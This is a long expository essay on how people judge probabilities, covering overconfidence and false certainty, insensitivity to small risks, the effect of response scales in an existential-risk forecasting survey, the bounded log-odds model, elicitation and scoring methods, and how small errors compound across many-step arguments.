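Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, attribute the error to how quiz questions are chosen. Their theory concerns questions such as which of two German cities has more inhabitants. People who can't remember the answer look for a clue, such as whether a city has a football team in the top division. In West Germany at the time, when only one of two cities had such a team, that city was the larger one in 91 per cent of pairs. Someone who has learned how reliable this clue is will be about 91 per cent confident, and will be right about 91 per cent of the time if the pairs are drawn at random.

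Quiz writers like surprising facts. Brenner and colleagues give the example of whether Rome or New York is further north. Rome is, which surprises most people because their usual clues suggest New York. In a quiz with many questions like this, sensible clues fail more often than in ordinary life, so people who rely on them look overconfident.

The theory explains certainty differently from lower levels of confidence. According to Gigerenzer and colleagues, people first try to answer from memory and simple logic, and look for clues only if that fails. If they succeed, for example because they recall that Bonn has more than 290,000 inhabitants and Heidelberg fewer than 200,000, they say they are 100 per cent sure. Memory can fail, so some of these answers will be wrong. Choosing questions at random would not prevent that, and Gigerenzer and colleagues say such failures contribute to overconfidence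 at 100 per cent.

The choice of questions matters for ordinary answers. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, collected results from 130 groups of people who had answered two-option general-knowledge questions. For 35 of the groups, researchers had drawn the questions at random from a defined set of things, such as all the countries in the world.

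| | Other questions (95 groups) | Random questions (35 groups) |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 73% | 73% |
| Answers that were right | 64% | 72% |
| Overconfidence, in points | 9 | 1 |

People were equally confident in both cases, but they were right more often on the random questions, and their overconfidence almost disappeared.

Critics argued instead that results like these arise because random questions are easier. People are usually overconfident on hard sets of questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern called the hard-easy effect, with the change at around 75 per cent right. Juslin and colleagues therefore compared sets of equal difficulty, on which people were right about 65 per cent of the time. Overconfidence was 5 points on the random questions and 10 on questions not chosen at random. Trick questions seem to explain about half of the overconfidence in this comparison.

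They also argue that the hard-easy effect is largely an artefact. Overconfidence is confidence minus accuracy, so a lucky run of answers raises accuracy and lowers overconfidence. Suppose people take several equally difficult quizzes, are 75 per cent confident on each, and would average 75 per cent right in the long run. By luck alone, they will get 80 per cent on some quizzes and 70 per cent on others. The quizzes with higher scores will look easy and show underconfidence, while those with lower scores will look hard and show overconfidence.

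The ends of the scale produce the same illusion. On a scale from 50 to 100 per cent, someone who is guessing can only err by stating too high a probability, and someone who knows every answer can only err by stating one that is too low. When Juslin and colleagues corrected their own laboratory's random-question data for both problems, the effect shrank by about two-thirds and was no longer statistically significant. They warn that each correction rests on assumptions, and that mistakes could accumulate when corrections are combined.

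Brenner and colleagues had already challenged the idea that choosing questions at random eliminates overconfidence. They cite an experiment by Griffin and Tversky, who drew pairs of American states at random and asked people which had the larger population. People were 75 per cent confident on average and right 68 per cent of the time. Brenner and colleagues also doubt that anyone can define the full set of questions that a random sample should represent, and they recommend studying predictions that people already make. Studies of such predictions have also found overconfidence, for instance in doctors' predictions of pneumonia and economists' forecasts of recession.

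In one experiment, 39 students read short descriptions of other students' personalities and predicted how those students had answered personal questions, such as whether they enjoyed gambling. Average confidence was 72.1 per cent and accuracy was 59.6 per cent, a gap of 12.5 points. Random error should produce some overconfidence on a task this hard, but Juslin and colleagues' estimate of the noise in answers to general-knowledge questions would predict a gap of only about 4 points at that level of accuracy.

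Both camps were mostly arguing about averages over the whole scale, which say little about the answers at 100 per cent.

### What noise leaves unexplained

Juslin and colleagues estimated the random error by fitting a model of sound beliefs plus noise to almost 40,000 answers from their laboratory. In the best fit, the noise had a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points. That is large for a scale only 50 points long, and it would blur any distinction between 99 and 99.9 per cent.

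A rough calculation indicates how much false certainty this noise could cause. Suppose that people's true beliefs are spread evenly between 50 and 100 per cent, that their errors follow a bell curve with that standard deviation, and that they write 100 whenever the belief plus the error is above 95. About 10 per cent of their certain answers would then be wrong. With harder questions, where beliefs are most common near 50 per cent and steadily rarer towards 100, the figure would be about 17 per cent.

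The actual error rates were 17 to 30 per cent in the first experiment of *Knowing with Certainty* and just over 25 per cent among Friedman's officials. Noise might therefore explain around half of these false certainties, or more where the questions were hard. This estimate is probably too high, because the model assumes that people have no bias and counts any overconfidence in the data as noise. Asking the same people the same questions twice would measure more directly how much their answers vary.

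Small slips cannot produce an error rate of 25 per cent. If every claim the officials called certain had deserved a probability of 90 per cent, only one in ten would have been wrong. To be wrong a quarter of the time, they must have been certain of claims that deserved 75 per cent on average.

Budescu and Wallsten, two of the three researchers behind the random-error account, later worked with Au to develop a method for testing whether apparent overconfidence exceeds what noise would produce in a perfectly calibrated person. When they applied it to a new experiment, they found clear overconfidence beyond that level (*On the Importance of Random Error in the Study of Probability Judgment*, 1997).

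Some of the disagreement was about what "overconfidence" meant. Harvey (1997), in *Confidence in Judgment*, observed that those who called it a by-product of random error seemed to use the term quite differently from the psychologists who had first tried to explain it. He concluded that no single theory could account for all the influences on confidence.

Some of the remaining bias may arise because people neglect the alternative. A person asked whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone might think only about how well "liqueur" fits, and feel confident if it fits well, even if "precious stone" would have seemed just as good. McKenzie (1997), in *Underweighting Alternatives and Overconfidence*, simulated a judge who assesses each answer accurately on its own but ignores the second when deciding how confident to be in the first. If each answer on its own seemed 80 per cent likely, she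 would be 80 per cent confident in the first when she should be 50 per cent confident. Over all combinations, her confidence averaged 74.7 per cent when it should have averaged 63.0 per cent.

Her overconfidence grew when McKenzie added more cases with probabilities near 0 and 100 per cent. He does not present this as an alternative explanation to noise or trick questions, since all three can contribute at once.

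### Relying on a noisy answer

Noise at the extremes harms people who act on stated probabilities, even when it is not a bias. The careless judge's beliefs are sound, but people who rely on her see only what she wrote. They can't tell the 180 claims that deserved 99.9 per cent from the 80 that didn't, so they face a 3.1 per cent chance of error.

She looks underconfident when a researcher sorts her answers by the true probabilities, but that doesn't help them, because they don't know the true probabilities. Brenner and colleagues make a similar point about a lawyer who tells a client that the chance of winning is 99 per cent, when only 75 per cent of the cases given that estimate succeed. The client has reason to be upset, whatever caused the error.

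Anyone with a record of the judge's past answers can correct for her slips by reading "99.9 per cent" as about 97 per cent. The corrected figure matches how often such claims are true overall, but it is much too low for most of them.

Asking her again works better. If her slips are independent and we accept only claims that she marks 99.9 per cent both times, 162 of the strong claims and 8 of the weaker ones remain, and the share of false claims falls from 3.1 to about 0.6 per cent. A third round lowers it to about 0.15 per cent, close to the 0.1 per cent she states. Repetition helps much less when a person is certain because of a false memory, since the same memory is likely to come back each time.

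## Telling one in a thousand from one in a million

Asking the careless judge again helped because she had sound beliefs and only sometimes wrote down the wrong number. Asking again won't help people who have no settled sense of how small a risk is. Researchers have looked for this problem by telling people the size of a small risk and measuring their reaction, and by asking people to estimate a small risk on different response scales.

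### Reactions to a stated risk

Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001), in *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, studied whether people could tell a safer chemical plant from a more dangerous one when told how likely a serious accident was. They could not do so without a lot of help. On average, people would pay about the same insurance premium for risks of 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million, as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein reports in *Probability Neglect* (2002). They would also pay about the same for risks of 1 in 650, 1 in 6,300 and 1 in 68,000.

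Each person saw only one of these risks, so the result does not mean people think 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million are equal. Most educated people would rank the two correctly if they saw them together. Kunreuther and colleagues explain the result by evaluability, the psychologist Christopher Hsee's term for how easily a person can judge a number on its own. Both risks seem small, and a person can't tell from either number alone how worried to be.

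Kunreuther and colleagues also compared the plant with other dangers, such as fatal car accidents. They concluded that people need fairly rich context to judge differences between low probabilities. In particular, people seem to need comparison scenarios with known probabilities, so they can draw on their own feelings about risk.

Seeing several risks together helps less than one might expect. Sunstein describes a study of fatal risks in which more than 40 per cent of people would pay the same to reduce a risk even when its size changed greatly. In another study, people knew that cutting their risk of a serious injury by 12 in 100,000 was better than cutting it by 4 in 100,000, but they would pay only 20 per cent more for the larger cut, although it was worth three times as much.

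Sunstein asked 83 law students at the University of Chicago how much they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. The risk was 1 in a million for some students and 1 in 100,000 for others. Half of the groups also read that the cancer was gruesome and intensely painful. The table shows the average payment, with the median in brackets.

| Risk | Plain description | Gruesome description |
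|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $71 ($25) | $133 ($100) |
| 1 in 100,000 | $194 ($100) | $241 ($100) |

A risk ten times as large raised the average payment 2.7-fold with the plain description and 1.8-fold with the gruesome one. Sunstein had predicted that strong emotions would make people less sensitive to probability, but the difference between the two increases was not statistically significant. The experiment is better evidence that people respond too little to probability in general. Paying $71 to remove a one in a million risk values one's life at $71 million, while paying $194 to remove a risk of 1 in 100,000 values it at $19 million. Random groups of law students are unlikely to differ that much in how highly they value their lives.

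The design probably made the students look somewhat less sensitive than they were. The highest answer they could tick was "$800 or more", so anyone who would have paid over $80 for the smaller risk could not have shown a tenfold increase. All the students were also paying to remove a risk completely, and people pay extra for that whatever the risk's initial size. But the ceiling has little effect on the medians, which rose only fourfold with the plain description and not at all with the gruesome one.

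Many people seem to sort small risks into "safe" and "unsafe" and mostly ignore their size beyond that. Below some threshold they pay little or nothing for insurance, and above it they pay far more than their expected loss. *High Stakes Decision Making* describes a laboratory experiment on insurance in which many people bid nothing. In another experiment, researchers told people that their chance of dying in an accident was 0.00000025 per car trip, or 1 in 4 million, and 90 per cent said they would not wear a seat belt. Over 55 years, two trips a day add up to about 40,000 trips and a roughly 1 in 100 chance of dying in an accident.

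These results fit the Forecasting Research Institute's description of people who treat tiny probabilities as zero until someone draws attention to the risk. Sunstein argues that this can be sensible for an individual, who has more important things to worry about than a 1 in 500,000 risk of death. But if 200 million people face that risk, about 400 of them will die, so a regulator cannot treat it as zero.

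Nearly all of these payments were hypothetical. Sunstein expects real markets to distinguish better between small risks, because a minority of well-informed buyers and workers can move prices and wages for everyone. Prices would then be more accurate even if a typical buyer could not say how large the risk is.

### Misjudging a risk and giving it too much weight

A person who would pay almost as much to avoid a one-in-a-million risk as a one-in-100,000 risk may know exactly how likely each one is and still give the smaller risk too much weight in her decision.

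Prospect theory, which Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, separates how likely a person thinks an outcome is from how much weight she gives that probability when she makes a decision. In the older theory of rational choice, she multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability *p*, while in prospect theory she multiplies it by a decision weight π(p). *Rediscovering Risk* explains that this weight describes how she uses the probability she was given. Suppose her decision weight for a one in a thousand chance is 0.01. She would pay as if the risk were one in a hundred, but if asked how large it was, she would correctly answer one in a thousand.

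An experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, which Sunstein describes, shows a distortion that can only be in the weights people give to probabilities, because the participants were told the probabilities. They were asked how much they would pay to avoid taking part in an imaginary experiment with some chance of a bad outcome. When the outcome was a $20 penalty, the median answer was $1 to avoid a 1 per cent chance and $18 to avoid a 99 per cent chance. When it was a short, painful electric shock, the median answers were $7 and $10.

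Sunstein and Zeckhauser point out in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* that prospect theory gives no reason to expect the ratio of decision weights to change so much with the kind of outcome. Decision weights may therefore be no more stable than the probability estimates people give.

Misjudging how likely something is makes for a more serious problem with the reliability of stated probabilities than weighing those probabilities badly. Someone else can redo the weighing if the stated numbers are accurate, but careful arithmetic can't correct wrong numbers. Experiments on willingness to pay can't separate the two errors very well, so asking people to state the probability gives better evidence.

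### Extinction in percentages and in odds

The Forecasting Research Institute found, almost by accident, that the response scale has an enormous effect on the probabilities people state. Between June and October 2022 it ran the Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and superforecasters estimated the chances of disasters such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI catastrophes. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gave the main results, in which the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6 per cent and the median superforecaster at 1 per cent.

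For comparison, the institute put the same question to 912 college graduates, whose median answer was 5 per cent. In a follow-up survey, it first showed people from the same sample ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance" of extinction.

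| | Extinction by 2100 | Extinction caused by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Percentages | 5% (1 in 20) | 2% (1 in 50) |
| "1 in X", after examples | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million |
| First answer divided by second | 750,000 | 600,000 |

The median fell by nearly six steps on the base-10 log-odds scale. To justify a change that large, a person would need evidence hundreds of thousands of times more likely if humanity survives than if it doesn't. These people had learned about lightning and presidents, which have almost no bearing on whether humanity survives.

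The simplest explanation for the gap is that most of these people had no particular number in mind and worked one out from cues in the question. Rounding can't explain it, because someone who believed the risk was 1 in 15 million and had to give a whole percentage would answer 0, not 5. A minority who wrote 50 to mean "I have no idea" would not explain it either, since a few high answers barely move a median.

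The public's median for extinction caused by AI was 40 per cent of its median for all extinction in the first survey and 50 per cent in the second. The ratio was 38 per cent for superforecasters and 50 per cent for experts. Comparing medians is crude, because the person who gave the median answer to one question may not have given it to the other. Still, the public's view of how the two risks compared seems to have been far steadier than its view of how large either one was.

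The survey can't show what caused the drop, because the institute changed the response scale from percentages to "1 in X" and added the examples at the same time. Readers who discussed the results online disagreed about which change mattered more. One thought the scale would matter even with few examples, because people usually see percentages in questions such as who will win an election, where the chances are between about 5 and 95 per cent, and see odds in lotteries. To this reader, 0.1 per cent felt like a low estimate of extinction and 1 in a thousand like a high one, although they are equal. Someone who wanted to say "possible but extremely unlikely" might therefore write a small percentage on one form and one in many millions on the other.

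Another reader suspected that the examples had caused the tiny answers, because seeing several very rare events could lower anyone's answer. The reader proposed an experiment to test whether the examples or the scale was responsible. One group would see rare events with their chances in percentages, such as 0.0003 per cent for death by lightning, and then answer in percentages. The other would see common events, such as rolling a five (1 in 6) or dying in a car accident (1 in 100), and then fill in "1 in X". Tiny answers from the first group would mean the examples were the cause, and tiny answers from the second would mean it was the scale.

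The survey also doesn't show which answer was closer to the truth. The median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from nuclear war alone at 0.074 per cent, about 11,000 times the public's second answer for extinction from all causes. Nobody can check either figure against a record of past human extinctions, and the smaller one isn't more careful just because it takes more digits to write.

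People cite experts' estimates as a reason to take AI risk seriously, so it matters a great deal whether experts would shift as much as the public did. An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, thought tournament participants would probably shift less, because most of the experts already had considered views on these risks and superforecasters are more used to using probabilities. The employee also said that the size of the effect had surprised everyone at the institute, which had not given this question much thought when designing the tournament.

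A critic accepted that experts would shift less than the public but replied that their shift could still be huge. Suppose the new format lowered superforecasters' answers a thousandfold and experts' answers ten-thousandfold, both far less than the public's drop. Superforecasters would then put the chance of extinction at 1 in 100,000, and experts would put it at about 1 in 170,000. The experts would now be less worried than the superforecasters, reversing the original order.

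The critic's point seems right but limited. Few participants changed their minds during the tournament, even though the institute paid them for persuading others. This suggests that their views were firm, but it doesn't show that they would have given the same estimates on another scale. A person can defend 3 per cent for months and still have picked the number from a range of familiar percentages. Settling this would require assigning experts to the different formats at random.

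The employee said that forecasting low probabilities was "very little studied" and that the institute had begun a project on it. The later journal article on the tournament, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues' *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025), acknowledges that even skilled forecasters are limited in how well they can anticipate rare or unprecedented events.

### The bounded log-odds model

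One explanation for this insensitivity is that the mind stores probabilities on a scale of limited length. *The bounded rationality of probability distortion* (Zhang, Ren and Maloney, 2020) turns this idea into a mathematical model, the bounded log-odds model. It extends Zhang and Maloney's earlier model, in which estimates are drawn towards a fixed anchor.

According to the new model, a person who sees or hears a probability *p* first converts it into log-odds. The model uses natural logarithms, so a tenfold change in the odds is about 2.3 units instead of 1. The mind can hold only values between a lower bound Δ⁻ and an upper bound Δ⁺, and it replaces anything outside them with the nearest bound. If Γ is the value after this cut, the mind then stretches the range between the bounds to fill an internal scale that runs from −Ψ to Ψ:

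Λ(p) = Ψ × [Γ − (Δ⁻ + Δ⁺)/2] ÷ [(Δ⁺ − Δ⁻)/2]

Random noise of constant size blurs every position on this internal scale. To compensate, the person mixes the blurred value with an anchor Λ₀, giving a final log-odds of ω × Λ(p) + (1 − ω) × Λ₀. The weight ω is at most 1 and is larger when the stored value is more reliable. Converting the result from log-odds back to a probability gives the estimate.

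The limited length of the internal scale forces a trade-off between range and precision. If the bounds are far apart, the scale covers many probabilities, but neighbouring ones lie so close together that noise makes them hard to tell apart. Moving the bounds closer together lets the person make fine distinctions between probabilities within them, but none between those outside. In Medical Xpress' *Scientists identify the cognitive limitations that hamper our decision-making* (2020), Maloney compared this to a microscope with variable magnification.

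Zhang and colleagues tested the bounded log-odds model on 75 people who did two tasks with the same 11 probabilities. In one task they chose between lotteries and sure amounts of money, and in the other they estimated what share of the dots on a screen were black or white. The researchers also reanalysed data from ten people in an earlier lottery experiment. They compared the model with 11 alternatives, each changing at least one assumption, for example by removing the bounds. The bounded log-odds model fitted best in both tasks.

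The bounds were surprisingly narrow, corresponding to about 16 and 80 per cent for the dots and about 35 and 85 per cent for the lotteries. Given how noisy people's internal scales were, these bounds were close to the best choice for preserving information about the probabilities in the tasks. Bounds at 1 and 99 per cent would have covered every probability shown, but would have preserved 12 to 17 per cent less information than the best bounds.

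A probability of one in a thousand has log-odds of −6.9, and one in a million has −13.8. Both are far below the lower bound of −1.64 from the dot task, so the mind would store both as 16 per cent. In the last step, ω depends on p(1 − p), which is practically zero for both, so the two estimates would be almost identical.

This is an extrapolation, because Zhang and colleagues tested only probabilities from 1 to 99 per cent. People may also adjust their bounds to suit the task. *Context Effects in the Judgment of Visual Relative-Frequency* reports that people's judgments of relative frequency adapt to the frequencies they have been seeing. Someone comparing causes of death, which are all unlikely, might move the whole range down and distinguish well between them.

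Even then, the range might be too narrow. The bounds in the dot task span a factor of about 20 in odds, while one in a thousand and one in a million differ by a factor of a thousand. Covering both would take a range of log-odds more than twice as wide, with more than twice the noise in the stored values. The institute's list of examples ran from 1 in 2 to 1 in 10 million, which would take a range more than five times as wide. If the limit works the same way for very small probabilities, such a list might draw people's attention to rare events without helping them tell those events apart.

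In *Automatic and Fast Encoding of Representational Uncertainty*, Ren, Luo and Zhang (2021) looked for signs of the last step in the brain activity of 22 people, who were tracking the share of dots of one colour in a rapid series of images. The activity followed this share, p, after about 300 milliseconds and the uncertainty, p(1 − p), after about 400, although the task didn't require people to keep track of uncertainty. This supports the idea that people automatically allow for noise. But the shares ranged only from 10 to 90 per cent, and dots are a poor way to study much smaller ones, because showing a share of one in a million would take at least a million dots.

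*Probability Distortions Reflect Boundary Repulsions* (Bedi, 2025) argues that people distort probabilities because they are making the best estimates they can from noisy information about a quantity with fixed limits. This account predicts that answers vary less near a boundary, and Bedi confirmed the effect in preregistered experiments. According to Bedi, existing models such as the bounded log-odds model can't explain it. Adding a boundary at 50 per cent also shifted the same people's valuations of lotteries by about 15 per cent.

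The bounded log-odds model also does a poor job of explaining false certainty. If the mind cuts off extreme values, even an event with a probability of 100 per cent should feel less than certain, yet the officials in Friedman's study gave thousands of answers of exactly 0 or 100 per cent. The model describes how people handle probabilities they are shown or told. Their confidence in their own answers may depend more on memory and on the alternatives they fail to consider.

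### Odds, lines and magnified scales

The obvious remedy for a coarse scale is a finer one, such as odds or "1 in X". These formats let people write one in a million as easily as one in a thousand, and they avoid strings of zeros. One in a thousand is 0.1 per cent, or 0.001 as a decimal, so a person who writes 0.001 in a box meant for percentages has stated 1 in 100,000, a hundred times too low. People used to such numbers also make mistakes. When readers discussed the tournament, one had to point out that 0.074 divided by 0.01 is 7.4, not 74.

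But answering in odds did not make the volunteers in *Knowing with Certainty* reliable. In the tournament's public survey, the "1 in X" format changed the answers greatly, with no sign that it made them more accurate.

People can mark a probability on a line instead of giving a number, but an ordinary line is too short to show extreme probabilities. On a line 10 centimetres long, one in a thousand is a tenth of a millimetre from the end and one in a million is a ten-thousandth of a millimetre. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes medical experts who used a line with only 0, 0.5 and 1 marked to estimate probabilities about cancer of the oesophagus. They were uncomfortable with the line because it gave them so little to go by. They also had to put several estimates on the same line, which seems to have tempted them to space their marks in a pleasing way.

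A magnified scale enlarges one end of the line. If the lowest 1 per cent fills 10 centimetres, one in a thousand is 1 centimetre from the end, which is easy to mark. One in a million is only a hundredth of a millimetre from the end, so a person would need a second magnification to mark it.

A logarithmic scale makes room for small probabilities by giving every tenfold change the same length. But where the designer ends the scale may influence the answers. The midpoint is one in a thousand on a scale that runs from certainty down to one in a million, and about 1 in 30,000 on one that runs down to one in a billion. People who space their marks to look neat, as the cancer experts apparently did, would give very different probabilities on the two scales. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people scales with different endpoints and checking whether their answers shift with the endpoint.

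The cancer experts had just as much trouble with two methods meant to make probabilities concrete. One asked them to imagine a hundred patients with certain characteristics. They found this very hard, if not impossible, because the disease is so rare in the Netherlands, and the smallest risk above zero that a hundred patients can show is 1 per cent. The other asked them to compare an event with a lottery whose odds they knew, but they often couldn't imagine the lotteries because the situations were so rare or unethical. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* reports the impressions of one group of experts, which are better evidence that the methods are hard to use than that they give wrong answers.

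### Reference events and comparisons in pairs

Reference events have better experimental support, at least for helping people understand a risk they are told about. Besides the chemical plant study, Sunstein describes experiments by Peter Sandman and colleagues on radiation from nuclear waste, which angers many people, and on radon, a natural gas that usually doesn't. When the two risks were equal, people felt far more threatened by the nuclear waste. This outrage had about as much effect as a 4,000-fold difference in risk. After the researchers added comparisons with normal levels of risk, outrage still had nearly as much effect as a 2,000-fold difference.

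Halving such an effect helps, but it still leaves a distortion larger than the gap between one in a thousand and one in a million. Sandman and colleagues found that comparisons work best when they come from a trusted, neutral source and include both a risk ladder, which shows risks in order of size, and a standard for when to act. A probability given alone may not help much, even from a source people trust.

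Asking people for their own estimates is riskier, because the choice of reference events can suggest an answer. In the tournament's second survey, the median estimate for extinction was slightly below the chance of a newborn becoming president. People may have reasoned carefully that extinction is less likely than that, or they may have inferred from the examples that the researchers expected a tiny number. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by giving some people a list that stopped at 1 in 1,000 and others a list that continued to 1 in a billion. If the answers followed the end of the list, people would be taking their estimates from the examples.

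Comparing two events is easier than putting a number on either, because people only have to say which is more likely. *Identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts*, a response to the institute's research plans, suggests exploring such comparative judgments. Given ten reference events ranked by probability, a person could place a new event among them in at most four comparisons by starting in the middle and halving the list each time.

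The steady ratio between estimates of extinction from AI and extinction from all causes suggests that people might be good at comparisons. The studies of willingness to pay suggest that they are better at ranking two risks than at judging how far apart they are. A comparison also can't make up for ignorance about the events being compared. Volunteers in the 1970s thought that accidents killed about as many people as diseases did, and relying on that belief would have led them to misplace a new danger. Printing the true figures next to the reference events corrects mistakes about those events, but not about the new danger.

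The answer is also only as precise as the list. If an event falls between death by lightning and a newborn becoming president, its probability could be from 1 in 300,000 to 1 in 10 million. This 33-fold range is still far narrower than the gap between the public's two answers about extinction.

### Scoring and practice

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, proposed further remedies before the tournament began. One is to replace the Brier score with a logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. A perfect score is 0. A forecaster who gives a probability of zero to something that then happens scores minus infinity and can never recover.

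A judge who says 99.9999 per cent when she should say 99.9 per cent barely worsens her average Brier score but raises her average logarithmic penalty by about 75 per cent. The logarithmic score therefore gives forecasters a much stronger reason to distinguish one in a thousand from one in a million.

The advantage appears only over many questions. In a test of 300 questions, this judge has about a three in four chance of making no errors, in which case the overconfident answers score better. A logarithmic score can reward people for knowing how small a probability is, but it can't teach them this, and questions about human extinction provide hardly any feedback to learn from.

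Another proposal is to fix the probability and let forecasters choose the outcome. Instead of asking for the chance that a disease will kill more than a million people, a researcher would ask what death toll has a 1 per cent, or 0.1 per cent, chance of being exceeded. Forecasters no longer have to invent a tiny number, and the researcher no longer suggests an answer by choosing the death toll. But forecasters still have to know what 0.1 per cent means, and the method works only for quantities, not for claims that are simply true or false.

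Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock also suggest that forecasters split a rare event into a tree of conditions. For example, a one-in-a-million disaster might require three failures, each with a 1 in 100 chance once the previous ones have happened. Forecasters then estimate chances of 1 in 100, which they have more experience with. However, if each estimate is three times too high, their product is 27 times too high.

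They also suggest that forecasters practise judging probabilities below 1 per cent in simulated worlds, where the designers know the right answers and feedback is immediate. They admit that training on one kind of problem often fails to carry over to another. When real events provide no feedback, they recommend checking whether a person's answers are at least consistent. For example, the chance of a war somewhere in the world can't be lower than the chance of a war in one region.

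The response to the institute's plans instead suggests measuring how well each forecaster handles small probabilities. The institute could then exclude those who do badly, or give their answers less weight, and see how much the tournament's results change. If the extinction estimates changed a lot, part of the disagreement in the tournament would come from errors in handling small probabilities rather than from different beliefs about the future. If they barely changed, the estimates could still be wrong, because people who handle small probabilities well could share the same mistaken beliefs about extinction.

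## How sure one can be of a conclusion that rests on many steps

Someone who confuses a one in a thousand chance of error with a one in a million chance can misjudge whether to trust a long argument. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and fails if any of them is wrong. If each step has a one in a thousand chance of error and the errors are independent, the chance that every step holds is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 per cent. If each step has a one in a million chance of error, that chance rises to 99.9 per cent.

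### Multiplying small errors

If each step has a probability *p* of being wrong, the chance that *n* independent steps all hold is (1 − p)ⁿ. The table shows this chance for arguments of different lengths.

| Per-step error | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% | practically 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% |
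| 1 in 10,000 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.999% | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% |

The same figures recur because the chance of making no errors depends almost entirely on n × p, the average number of errors in the argument. When that average is one, the chance is about 37 per cent, whether the argument has 100 steps or 10,000. The same calculation applies to repeated dangers. A person who took a one in a thousand risk of death every day would have about a one in three chance of surviving for three years.

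To be 99 per cent sure that all 1,000 steps hold, one needs an error rate of about 1 in 100,000 per step. By the 3/n rule, someone would have to judge about 300,000 single steps without a mistake to show that they are that reliable.

A conclusion can be true even if a step in the argument for it is wrong. If half of all flawed arguments of some kind had true conclusions, an argument of that kind with a 37 per cent chance of holding would make its conclusion about 68 per cent likely, which is still far from proof.

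### Connected errors

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* explains that if the premises of a valid argument are true, its conclusion must be true. But the conclusion may not be very likely even if each premise is. Suppose a lottery has 1,000 tickets, exactly one of which will win. Each ticket is 99.9 per cent likely to lose, but the 1,000 claims that a particular ticket will lose together imply that no ticket will win, which is certainly false.

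Adams and Levine, who discussed this paradox in 1975, define the uncertainty of a statement as the probability that it is false. They give a theorem that the uncertainty of a validly drawn conclusion can't exceed the sum of the uncertainties of its premises, however the errors are connected. This follows from the union bound, the rule that the chance of at least one of several things happening is never more than the sum of their separate chances. Applying the bound requires only that sum, not the separate chances, as *A Short Survey on Bounding the Union Probability Using Partial Information* (2017) points out.

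If each of 1,000 steps has a one in a million chance of error, those chances add up to one in a thousand, so the conclusion is at least 99.9 per cent likely, however the errors are related. If each step has a one in a thousand chance of error, the sum is 100 per cent and the theorem guarantees nothing. The lottery is this worst case, because exactly one of its 1,000 claims is false in every draw. An argument with a single false step hidden at random among its 1,000 would be just as bad.

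At the other extreme, all the steps might fail together or not at all. The chance that the argument fails would then be one in a thousand, the same as for a single step. So if we know only that each of 1,000 steps has a one in a thousand chance of error, the chance that the whole argument holds could be anything from 0 to 99.9 per cent.

Knowing how often pairs of steps fail together narrows this range. By the Bonferroni inequality, which the survey also covers, the chance of at least one failure is no lower than the sum of the separate chances minus the sum of the chances that each pair fails together. If every pair of the 1,000 steps has a one in a million chance of failing together, as it would if the errors were independent, the chance that the argument contains an error is at least about 50 per cent.

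Errors often share a cause, which can make a reader more likely to judge every step of a long argument correctly. Suppose a reader is exhausted one day in ten. On those days she misjudges one step in a hundred, and on all other days she makes no mistakes, so her average error rate is one in a thousand. If she reads a 1,000-step argument in a single day, she has about a 90 per cent chance of judging every step correctly, compared with 37 per cent if her errors were independent. Her average error rate is the same in both cases, but here all her mistakes fall in the arguments she reads while exhausted.

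When people rely on one judgment to catch mistakes in another, a shared cause of error makes the check less reliable. If two checkers each overlook 1 error in 1,000 and their lapses are independent, they will both overlook the same error one time in a million. If a tenth of each checker's lapses come from misleading wording that fools them both, they will both overlook about 1 error in 10,000, a hundred times as many.

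### Judging several events together

Few people can do this multiplication in their heads, and many don't seem to know a simpler rule that follows from it. The probability that several events all happen can't be higher than the probability of the least likely one. Fischhoff (1985), in *Judging Unlikely Conjunctions*, tested whether people follow this rule when the events are very simple.

Fischhoff, a psychologist who co-wrote *Knowing with Certainty*, recruited 210 paid volunteers through the University of Oregon's student newspaper. Most saw drawings of three spinners, each a disc with a black sector and an arrow, and estimated the chance that all three arrows would stop on black. One group saw three percentages instead. Each person judged 12 sets, whose true probabilities were about 0.2, 1.6 or 12.5 per cent.

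Only 22 per cent of the volunteers followed the rule on all 12 sets, and 45 per cent broke it at most twice. Another 27 per cent broke it at least ten times. Fischhoff scored the spinner answers leniently, counting one as a violation only if it was more than two percentage points above the smallest single chance. The table shows the average estimates.

| True probability | All volunteers | Broke the rule at most twice | Broke the rule at least ten times |
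|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 7.7% | 1.5% | 19% |
| 1.6% | 13.5% | 3.9% | 30% |
| 12.5% | 32% | 15% | 53% |

On average, volunteers rated the rarest combinations almost 40 times too likely. A few very high answers may have raised this average, so the typical volunteer was probably off by less. But even those who mostly followed the rule overestimated the rarest combinations about sevenfold.

The volunteers had trouble mainly with combining chances. When they saw a single spinner with a 0.2 per cent chance of black, their average estimates were between 0.7 and 1 per cent. They judged larger single sectors almost perfectly. But when the 0.2 per cent chance came from three spinners together, these groups put it at 6 to 9 per cent.

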